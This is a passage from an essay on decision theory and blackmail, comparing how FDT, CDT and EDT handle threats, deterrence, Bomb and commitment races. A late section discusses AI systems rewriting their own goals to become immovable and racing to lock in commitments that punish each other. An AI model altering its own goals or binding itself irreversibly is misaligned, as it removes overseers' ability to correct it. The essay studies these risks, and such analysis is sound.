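Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time he wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A target who would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000. A target who would refuse gets a letter only when he makes this mistake, and it then costs her $1,000,000, so her average loss is $900. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even when she is holding a letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Critics have built harsher cases of this kind, including one called Bomb. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average and she would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.

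The margin for error is so small because the harm is a thousand times the demand. Consider a milder threat, with a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $10,000. The threatener is right about any given target with probability *p*. He threatens everyone he expects to pay, and he always follows through. A target with a policy of paying receives a threat with probability *p*. A target with a policy of refusing receives one only when he gets her wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*. Their average losses are:

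- paying: $1,000 × *p*
- refusing: $10,000 × (1 − *p*)

Refusing is cheaper only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Accuracy | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990 | $100 |
| 0.95 | $950 | $500 |
| 0.90 | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.80 | $800 | $2,000 |

If the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the demand. It is 60% for counterfactual blackmail, where the harm is $150 million and the demand is $100 million, and about 99.9% for mechanical blackmail. In Newcomb's problem the threshold was only 50.05%, because a one-boxer risks $1,000 to gain $1 million, whereas someone who refuses the milder threat saves $1,000 if the forecast is right and loses $10,000 if it is wrong.

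A threatener can exploit this by asking for less, as Ellsberg's could. If he is 99% accurate and threatens a harm of $10,000, a policy of refusing costs the target $100 on average. She would do better to pay any demand below about $101, and a follower of FDT would pay it.

The thought experiments assume these accuracies. They show that a follower of FDT refuses the $1,000 demand at 99% accuracy and pays it at 80%, but not that anyone can predict a stranger's response to a threat with 91% accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict an artificial agent's choice 90% of the time, which is ample for Newcomb's problem but slightly too low to make refusal the better choice in the example above.

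Topper compares such forecasts to judging people by their reputation, which makes them sound more ordinary. But reputation works causally, so a threatener who relies on it gives the target no acausal reason to refuse. The predictor in the thought experiments has to know something about the target's decision procedure that her record doesn't show. Whether real threateners ever know that much is a factual question.

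### What other targets would do

The example also assumes that the threatener threatens everyone he expects to pay. With the costs in the earlier example, that makes sense for him only if his forecasts of payment are right at least 40% of the time. Whether they are right that often depends on how common payers are.

Suppose his forecasts are 90% accurate and 5% of targets would pay. Out of 1,000 targets, 50 are payers, and he correctly identifies 45 of them. He also mistakes 95 of the 950 refusers for payers. So he expects payment from 140 people, but only 45 of them, or about 32%, would pay. That is below 40%, so he threatens nobody.

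If 10% of 1,000 targets would pay, he correctly identifies 90 of the 100 payers and mistakes 90 of the 900 refusers for payers. Half of the people he expects to pay would then do so, and he resumes making threats. With these costs, he resumes once about 7% of targets would pay.

A target's safety therefore depends on what other targets would do. When 5% would pay, the payers are as safe as everyone else, because there are enough refusers to make threats unprofitable. When 10% would pay, a refuser whose own policy has not changed faces a threat one time in ten, at an average cost of $1,000. More accurate forecasts can also make refusers less safe. If the threatener's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while 5% of targets would pay, half of the targets he predicts will pay actually would. He then starts making threats again, and refusers go from receiving no threats to receiving one 5% of the time.

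A follower of FDT has to ask whether the other targets decide as she does. In a related problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can spend $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. Ten followers of CDT who know each other's theory stay at home, unless they are already convinced that the rest will vote. Ten followers of FDT vote, because each knows that the others reason the same way. If all targets followed FDT and knew it, similar reasoning would lead them all to refuse. A threatener who understood this would threaten nobody, even if he could not tell targets apart. But if the others decide on unrelated grounds, she has to take the share of payers as given. If the threatener's predictions are 90% accurate and 10% of targets are payers, paying costs her $900 on average and refusing costs $1,000, so she should pay.

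Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to give this kind of weight to other people who use the same theory. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So if he follows FDT, he has children and ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT.

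The share of people who would pay also complicates a broader claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem, though they acknowledge that they have no formal test. A problem seems to meet this definition if the threatener responds only to what he expects this target to do, but this is less clear if he first checks whether enough other people would pay.

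### Paying for good news

Followers of EDT have a further weakness, which appears when a predictor asks for money without threatening any harm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or if the house has termites and she will not pay. He explains this rule in the letter. The case is known as *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the letter is sent only when exactly one of two things is true, that the house has termites or that she will pay.

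| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, a follower of EDT sees that paying would mean the house is sound, while refusing would mean it has termites. Paying is much better news, so she pays. A follower of CDT refuses, since paying can't affect whether there are termites and only makes her $1,000 poorer. A follower of FDT also refuses, because her answer could affect whether the predictor wrote to her but not whether she has termites.

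Soares and Fallenstein give figures for an earlier version. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks for $100 million. An agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from scandals. An agent that would pay has just as many scandals and also hands over $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases, so it loses $100.2 million on average.

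In a note on the *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and has no plan to harm an owner who refuses. That is a reason to keep the case separate from mechanical blackmail. The homeowner's payment prevents no harm, but paying in mechanical blackmail does, and the dispute there is about whether the target should also consider how her answer affects the forecast.

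Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports the philosopher David Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". They offer a case that they think supports it better, because it needs no predictor. Captors flip a fair coin in private. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light. After tails the light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green, and after heads it is the other way round. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will also be red. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

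If John does not pay, a red light means that he is 90% likely to face torture. If he does pay, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, because he may have rigged it himself. Over the two rounds, a John who pays sees an average of 1.89 red lights after tails and 0.29 after heads, so the probability of tails given a red light is 1.89/(1.89 + 0.29), or about 86.7%. A follower of EDT pays if this lower probability of torture is worth more to him than the dollar, even though paying does not affect the coin. Followers of CDT and FDT do not pay.

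Two-boxers have long faced the objection that they end up poorer, and Isaacs and Levinstein also raise it against EDT. Prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as those who don't, and they have less money. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) had attacked EDT with another case of uncertain memory, using a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

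### Replies on behalf of EDT

Evidential theorists can question the details of John's case. Some philosophers think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, so Isaacs and Levinstein offer a version with twins who are certain to make the same choice. Others hold that when John sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once, in which case a follower of EDT would not pay. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by making one light bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice, and the figure of 0.867 stays the same.

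An evidential theorist could also require agents to choose only acts they would still prefer once they were sure of choosing them. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this would plausibly stop John from paying, but they doubt the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. Yudkowsky and Soares say the requirement does not help the homeowner, who pays even if she knows that she will. They also say she is not helped by the argument that an agent who knows her own desires well enough learns nothing more from her act. The predictor's letter is tied to what she does, and it remains so even if she knows her motives.

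A repair in *Egan and Agents* goes further by having the agent use made-up conditional probabilities, the same for every option, when states of the world are correlated with an act but not caused by it. If the homeowner did this, she would treat termites as equally likely whether or not she paid, so she would refuse. She would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, giving up the verdict that attracts many people to EDT.

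The more promising reply is to evaluate policies. Before any letter arrives, the fact that she would pay is no evidence about termites, only evidence that she will sometimes lose another $1,000. A follower of EDT who could commit at that point would commit to refusing, and John would do the same before he saw his first light. So an evidential theorist can say that the mistake is choosing after the evidence has come in, not counting correlations. A follower of this updateless form of EDT refuses in XOR blackmail and in mechanical blackmail, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But this is a different theory from the one Isaacs and Levinstein criticize, and anyone who adopts it has accepted much of the case for policy-based theories.

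An evidential theorist who does not want to go that far can defend paying directly. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The usual reply is that this comparison leaves out the payers whose houses have termites, because the predictor never writes to them. Among all homeowners, termites are equally common in payers and refusers, and the payers are poorer. But followers of FDT rely on the same wider count to justify refusing in mechanical blackmail. Among people who have received the blackmailer's letter, payers again lose $1,000 and refusers $1,000,000.

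## Whether to keep to the policy after it has failed to deter

People adopt a policy of refusing threats in order to deter them. If a threat arrives anyway, the target would now do better to give in, just as a threatener whose target has refused would do better not to follow through. In both cases, the plan was the best one to make beforehand. Philosophers were debating whether such a plan still gives a reason to act long before anyone proposed FDT, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

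### Intending to retaliate

David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) briefly states the *paradox of deterrence*. The best way to dissuade someone from doing harm may be to threaten retaliation. An idle threat may not be enough, so the person making it may have to really intend to retaliate, which leaves him disposed to do it. Yet if the harm happens anyway, retaliating would add more harm and serve no purpose.

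Suppose a country faces a 40% chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 50 on some scale. If its leaders sincerely intend to retaliate, the chance falls to 5%, but retaliating would widen the war and raise the total loss to 100. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20 without the intention and 0.05 × 100 = 5 with it, so the intention is worth having. But if the attack comes anyway, the country loses 50 if its leaders hold back and 100 if they retaliate.

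In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that it can be morally right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do, and that a good and rational person may be unable to form it because she knows she would not go through with it. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) sets out a related charge, that people who run a nuclear deterrent must be irrational if they really are prepared to retaliate, because they must have failed to see that retaliating would be irrational.

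David Gauthier defended deterrence in 1984. As the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarizes his position, an act that does nothing for the agent's aim can still be rational if forming the intention to do it leads others to advance that aim. On this view, the leaders in the example should retaliate. They accepted a 5% chance of losing 100 as part of a plan that reduced their expected loss from 20 to 5.

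### Reasons that come from a plan

Gauthier (1994) worked the argument out in more detail, and it counted against his own earlier defence of deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* begins with two farmers who would both gain by helping each other harvest. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before the second's. The second will help him only if she expects help in return, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will have no selfish reason to return the help. He is also a poor liar, so if he always does whatever is best for him from that moment on, she can foresee that he won't help, and they both harvest alone.

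The farmer is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker. Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. A way of deliberating affects a person's life through the acts it leads to and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. Gauthier therefore calls a way of deliberating rational if it makes the person's life go as well as possible, and an act rational if it results from deliberating in that way. By this standard, it is rational for the farmer to return the help.

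Gauthier then considers an objection that he says may be Parfit's. The objector agrees that the farmer should convince himself that returning the help is rational, because he can then promise it sincerely, but holds that this belief is false. Gauthier finds this position consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since people who reason correctly would have to make themselves reason badly to get what they want. He thinks an account that avoids this result is better, if there is one. Parfit could accept that the position has this result and deny that it is a fault, because he thought a theory of rationality could tell people to become irrational without being mistaken.

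Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) raises the same issue. In Gauthier's version, a wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. He is very good at discerning intentions. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By eight o'clock the money is either in the account or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that.

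Kavka thinks it could not be rational to drink the toxin. A woman who knows this about herself cannot form the intention to drink it, so she doesn't get the money. Gauthier thinks she should form the intention and then drink. He points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into her mouth at eight, if that would convince the scholar. Making up her mind to drink would win the same million without the couch. But she could then still refuse to drink in the morning, whereas on the couch she would have no choice. The objector can therefore agree that making up her mind is the better method, if she can manage it, and still say that drinking is irrational.

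### Why a failed threat is different

Gauthier had to limit his principle, because some promises are foolish to keep. He proposed that a person should keep a commitment if she expects that doing so will leave her better off than if she had never made it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best from then on. The farmer who returns the help meets this condition, because without his assurance he would have harvested alone. So does the woman who drinks the toxin, because she gains a million dollars and is ill for only a day.

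Threats normally fail the test. Gauthier imagines two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. One man plans to stop contributing, expecting his neighbour to maintain the lane alone, and she threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he does. Suppose she would lose 10 by maintaining it alone and 20 by letting it fall into disrepair. If he stops and she carries out the threat, she loses 20, but she would have lost only 10 if she had never made it. So it is not rational for her to carry out the threat, and since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make it either. Gauthier acknowledged that if this account was right, his defence of deterrence had been mistaken.

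Someone who gives an assurance has to keep it if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to decide whether to carry it out only if it has already failed to get him anything.

A resolution to refuse resembles a threat in this respect. In mechanical blackmail, a program will do $1,000,000 of harm unless its target pays $1,000. Suppose the target had resolved to refuse but gets the letter anyway. Refusing now would cost her $1,000,000, whereas without the resolution she would have received the letter and paid $1,000. Keeping the resolution would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test she should pay. By the same test, the hitchhiker should pay his driver, because without a commitment to pay he would have died in the desert. Someone can therefore agree with followers of FDT about the hitchhiker, for Gauthier's reasons, but disagree with them about whether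 to pay once a threat has arrived.

The result could change if the test applied to a policy covering many threats, and Gauthier discusses policies later in the essay. Suppose a threatener makes 20 threats, gains 10 from each of the 19 that work, and loses 10 by carrying out the one that fails. He is 180 better off than if he had made no threats, so he would pass the test. A country with nuclear weapons might fail it, because it could lose more from a single failure than it had gained from all its successes.

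MacIntosh thinks neither version of Gauthier's theory achieves what Gauthier wanted. He argues that each ends up approving the same acts as the ordinary theory, on which it isn't rational to keep assurances or to carry out threats. He thinks a correct theory would count both as rational.

### One dollar to a blackmailer

Schwarz makes a similar complaint about FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting how people will react. She is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Followers of FDT refuse because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed.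 Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

Because the demand is just $1, the blackmailer must be extremely accurate for refusing to be the better policy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he must mistakenly blackmail fewer than one refuser in a million. If he makes more mistakes than that, a follower of FDT pays the dollar too.

Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He then argues that which agents do better depends on who is being compared. Among people who have to choose whether to pay, those who pay do better. If the comparison also includes people whom the blackmailer leaves alone, refusers may do better. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent would want to include the people left alone. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory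 is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove this either.

Schwarz also finds it odd how followers of FDT evaluate a refusal. If the woman refused, she would be ruined, but their argument for refusing relies on a different situation, in which the blackmailer never approaches her and she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that they are really asking what would be true if FDT recommended refusing. He wonders why they don't instead suppose that the woman is the kind of person who refuses, an ordinary supposition that doesn't require imagining a mathematical falsehood.

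### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher example, *Bomb*, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she foresaw that the agent would take the right one. In a note, the predictor told the agent that she had foreseen this. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

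| | Predictor foresaw left, so no bomb | Predictor foresaw right, so bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | Loses nothing | Burns to death |
| Take the right box | Loses $100 | Loses $100 |

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes the left box even though she can see the bomb, because she compares policies across both cases, with and without a bomb. Taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left box is free and kills her only if the predictor is wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected loss from that risk is $10⁻¹⁷. Taking the right box would be the better policy only if she valued her life at more than $10²⁶.

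The case for taking the left box depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If the predictor were wrong one time in a thousand, a policy of taking the left box would cost the same agent $10,000 on average, so a follower of FDT would take the right box.

MacAskill says that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the basic principle that someone who is certain about her situation and about what each option will bring should take the option that is best for her. He says a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well for those who think nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. His example involves no threat, but the agent is in the same position as a refuser who has received a letter. The predictor has misjudged her, and keeping to her policy would now be very bad for her.

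### A bet that has already lost

The researcher Abram Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay, comparing the agent to a gambler who makes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational, even though it was a good one.

The comparison leaves out the choice the agent still has. A gambler can do nothing once the dice have fallen, but the agent can take the right box and live. Demski's fuller answer is that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that agents should be judged by how they do over the whole process. Taking the left box is part of the best strategy by that standard, but MacAskill disputes the standard. In game-theoretic terms, Demski drops subgame perfection, the requirement Selten used to rule out threats that a kidnapper would not carry out.

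MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier probabilities would mean ignoring what one has since learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then discovered that she preferred hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski answered that this person's best plan in advance was to choose whichever she turned out to prefer, so she should have hummus whether her choice is judged by earlier or current probabilities. The two standards give different answers only in cases like Bomb, where an agent's plan affects what situation she is likely to be in when she carries it out.

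A stronger reply is that the situation is impossible, because a predictor who never made mistakes would never show a bomb to someone who would take the left box. When a commenter made this argument about Schwarz's examples, Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are sometimes wrong. However rarely they are wrong, someone who would take the left box could still be shown a bomb and have to choose. The rarity of the case is a good reason not to worry much about it when designing an agent, but it doesn't settle which box someone facing the bomb should take.

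*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and concludes from this that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem. But a causal theorist can accept that the forecast depended on the agent's procedure and still deny that this matters once she can see the bomb.

### Whether the agent is the simulation

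Soares and Fallenstein suggested that someone who refuses to give in to a threat acts as if she might be only the threatener's prediction of her. A defender of FDT made the same point against Schwarz, whose example does not specify whether the person facing the blackmailer is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

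The suggestion is more plausible in Bomb, where the predictor did run a simulation, but it depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one can tell that she is real and that the predictor was wrong. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that a follower of UDT would then take the right box like everyone else. The agent is unable to tell whether she is real or simulated only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

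Even then, she has a reason to take the left box only if she cares about someone else. If she is the simulation, taking it saves the real agent $100. A purely selfish agent takes the right box, since taking the left box makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and kills her if she is real. The commenter added that a follower of UDT cannot be selfish in this way, because UDT requires preferences about how the whole world goes.

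For a follower of CDT, caring about the real agent is not enough either. Suppose she cares about the real agent as much as about herself:

- If she expects to take the right box, the simulation and the real agent will both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking the left box then gives an even chance of saving $100 and an even chance of death, so she takes the right one.
- If she expects to take the left box, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation. She takes the left one.

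She has reason to do whichever she expects. If she might be a simulation, she lacks the certainty that Guaranteed Payoffs requires, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to take the left box. The possibility of being simulated also doesn't help a target whose threatener predicts her choice without simulating her, unless, as some people suggest, any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would itself be conscious.

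### Commitments that others can observe

One argument for FDT is that its followers will end up with more resources, so competition will favour them. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputes this. A follower of CDT who expects to meet threateners can commit to resisting them, and others will learn of the commitment and leave her alone. DiGiovanni thinks competition favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, not agents who do things that would have helped only if they had had a chance to influence others' expectations.

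He and a commenter called interstice argued about a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100). Interstice said that a follower of CDT would therefore commit to paying, or would end up poorer than agents who pay. If followers of CDT keep committing themselves to act like followers of policy-based theories, competition seems to favour those theories after all.

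DiGiovanni replied that he had in mind an agent who never had a chance to commit and finds herself facing the request. At that point, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that if followers of CDT often turned themselves into followers of FDT, it would be fair to say CDT was losing the competition. DiGiovanni answered that they have no reason to change so completely, because they gain from a commitment only where it causes someone else to act differently.

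Followers of FDT can agree with DiGiovanni when no forecast depended on the target's decision procedure, or when the target made a binding commitment in time. They still disagree about cases like retro blackmail, where the forecast does depend on the target's procedure but an observable commitment would come too late.

DiGiovanni thinks people have overstated how common such cases are. For example, a job candidate who resolves to be bold looks more confident, and the interviewer responds to that, but the resolution causes both the confident look and the response. Leong objected that trying to cultivate a habit is not the same as being that kind of person. DiGiovanni also cites Bell and colleagues (2021) on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They showed that, under some assumptions, one family of these methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in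 Newcomb's problem. This is evidence about what this kind of training produces, but it doesn't show which agents would end up richer.

### What "rational" applies to

Much of the dispute is about whether "rational" describes acts, plans or dispositions. MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging acts, from a *decision procedure*, the set of rules a person follows when choosing. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, rules and characters separately. It can then be right to pay a blackmailer and also right to be the sort of person who would refuse. This is close to Parfit's view, but MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because the act and the disposition are different.

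Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best act. He argues that followers of CDT and EDT, judging by their own standards, would often choose FDT for their future problems, whereas a follower of FDT would keep FDT. Retro blackmail is an exception for followers of CDT. They would choose a replacement that resembles FDT only for predictions the change can still influence.

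No experiment could settle this part of the argument, because Parfit and Gauthier could agree about what the retiring farmer should believe, what he will do and how well off he will be, and still disagree about whether he acts rationally when he returns the help. The disagreement matters in practice to someone who has received a letter demanding payment and has not bound herself in advance, since she must either pay or refuse.

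Other disagreements are factual, such as whether people can make themselves into refusers, how accurately threateners predict, and whether those predictions depend on what the target would decide. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting someone don't involve anything like a copy of that person's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only the agent's nationality. Such a forecast, like the driver's judgement of a cold manner, gives a follower of FDT no acausal reason to refuse.

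He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators are computing the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different things if it means "negative". Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge for FDT, but thinks that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on which computation is taking place.

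## When both sides can commit, and what counts as a threat

A policy of refusing protects a target only if threateners leave refusers alone. In mechanical blackmail this holds by assumption, because the blackmailer starts his program only if he foresees payment. But if a target can have a policy of never paying, a threatener can have a policy of threatening everybody and always following through, whatever he foresees. This is the *symmetry objection* to the argument for refusing.

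Suppose a threatener demands $1,000 and threatens to do $10,000 of harm if the target refuses. Making the threat costs the threatener $100, and carrying it out costs another $500. Each side can predict the other perfectly. Each cell gives the threatener's result first and the target's second.

| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens everyone | +$900, −$1,000 | −$600, −$10,000 |
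| Threatens only those who would pay | +$900, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |

Two of the four cells are equilibria, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own disposition. In the top left, the target pays because refusing this man would cost her $10,000. He has no reason to become more selective, since he collects $900 either way. In the bottom right, he leaves her alone because threatening her would cost him $600, and she has no reason to become a payer.

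Prediction does not determine which of the two equilibria occurs, because when each side foresees the other, all the forecasts are correct in both. When only one side's disposition is settled, the outcome depends on whose it is: the target pays if she foresees that the threatener will carry out his threat, and he leaves her alone if he foresees that she will refuse.

A defender of refusing can point out that the top-left equilibrium is fragile. If there is any chance that the target will refuse, the threatener does better to be selective. His only reason to threaten everyone is that this might turn refusers into payers. But refusing has a similar weakness, since it costs the target $9,000 more than paying when the threatener is indiscriminate. How well each policy does depends on who is on the other side. Refusing is cheaper than paying only if fewer than one threatener in ten is indiscriminate.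 An agent can use FDT to choose a policy given that proportion, but must estimate the proportion some other way.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial agent could rewrite its own goals to give itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, or to leaving its own threats unfulfilled. The change works as a commitment only if others can observe at least part of it. They add that reputation would restrain such an agent less than it restrains people, because the agent could rewrite itself to be trustworthy after breaking a promise.

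### Commitment races

The side that settles its disposition first does better, so both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the danger this creates for consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them "bullies", because they threaten anyone who might yield and who won't retaliate, and "cowards", because they yield to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins if the other can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

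Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. Thinking carefully about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, because an agent that learns its opponent will not back down will give way. He also says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Adopting UDT would then be a move in the race to commit, and an agent that adopted it too early could be stuck with whatever it believed at the time.

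His main example is of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying and only later discover that they define it differently. The first thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose the first system can have up to 50 units while the second still gets 100. Beyond 50, each extra unit for the first takes two from the second. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each, and the Nash solution gives the first 50 and the second 100. If the first system insists on 67 and the second on 100, each is demanding what it considers fair, but each also counts the other's demand as bullying and has resolved to punish it.

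One objection is that such capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each would benefit individually from committing sooner, so they might commit before they were wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that destructive fights are rare among people. He answers that software, unlike people, could bind itself just by altering its code. He is not certain that the problem is big. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and says he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

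The option of adding an escape clause to a commitment may not prevent conflict. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example. Two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands proved incompatible, but might keep its commitment unconditional because it expects the other to exploit that promise by demanding more.

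Very capable agents might still be able to avoid commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes that agents must hurry to commit. It argues that an agent needs to commit only before it looks at the other's commitment, so it can put off looking and think for as long as it likes. It also recommends that both sides attach graduated penalties to their demands, so that a small mismatch does only a little damage.

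In the essay's example, two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Since each penalty makes the other side fall further short, the process continues until both have 47%. The second penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wanted only 30%, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

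The damage grows quickly with the size of the mismatch. Under the same rule, two agents that each demand *d*% get 200 − 3*d* percent each. If both demand 60%, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, each would get 20% and they would destroy 60% of the pie. The proposal therefore relies on capable agents making similar guesses about what the other will think fair.

The essay's author soon became less confident, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. A few days later the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent with a policy of resisting could add an exception and yield to opponents that made themselves immovable without foreseeing the exception. This would save the agent from some fights without encouraging anyone to become immovable, because the exception applies only to opponents that did not know about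 it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that commits blindly wins after all. The author now claims only that graduated penalties would stop a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

A commenter defended resistance on different grounds, arguing that refusing an immovable opponent punishes the earlier decision to create it, even if the opponent can no longer respond. If unfair agents often turned themselves into immovable ones and hid their origins, others would come to suspect every immovable agent and refuse them all. The essay's author thought this might be right, but only if the earlier decision-maker had at least roughly anticipated the refusal, because otherwise the refusal would punish it without having deterred it.

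### Telling threats from offers

An agent that refused every proposal benefiting the other side would be safe from extortion, but it would also turn down the driver in the desert. The usual advice is to refuse threats and accept offers, which requires a *baseline* for judging whether a proposal leaves the agent worse off.

The law scholar and political theorist Russell Hardin begins *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* (1993) with an early meaning of "blackmail", the tribute that English people along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains to escape raids. A chieftain who kept other raiders away was selling a service, while one who merely held back his own men was committing extortion. The farmer hands over cattle and avoids a raid in both cases, so payoffs alone don't reveal the difference, which is what would have happened without the chieftain. Hardin notes that blackmail which leaves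 both parties better off than no deal has the same strategic structure as ordinary exchange, and argues that calling one of them wrong requires a moral premise as well as the facts.

Three baselines lead to different answers in two ordinary cases. In the first, two people can earn $100 together but nothing apart, and one says he will walk away unless he gets $80. In the second, a dealer values a painting at $400 but refuses to sell it for less than $500, and the buyer would pay up to $600.

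| Baseline | Demand for 80% of the gain | Refusal to sell below $500 |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the other party | Offer: she would have had nothing, and now she can have $20 | Offer: she would have had no painting |
| What is normal | Threat if people usually share equally; offer if 80–20 is usual | Threat if such paintings usually sell for $450; offer if $500 is usual |
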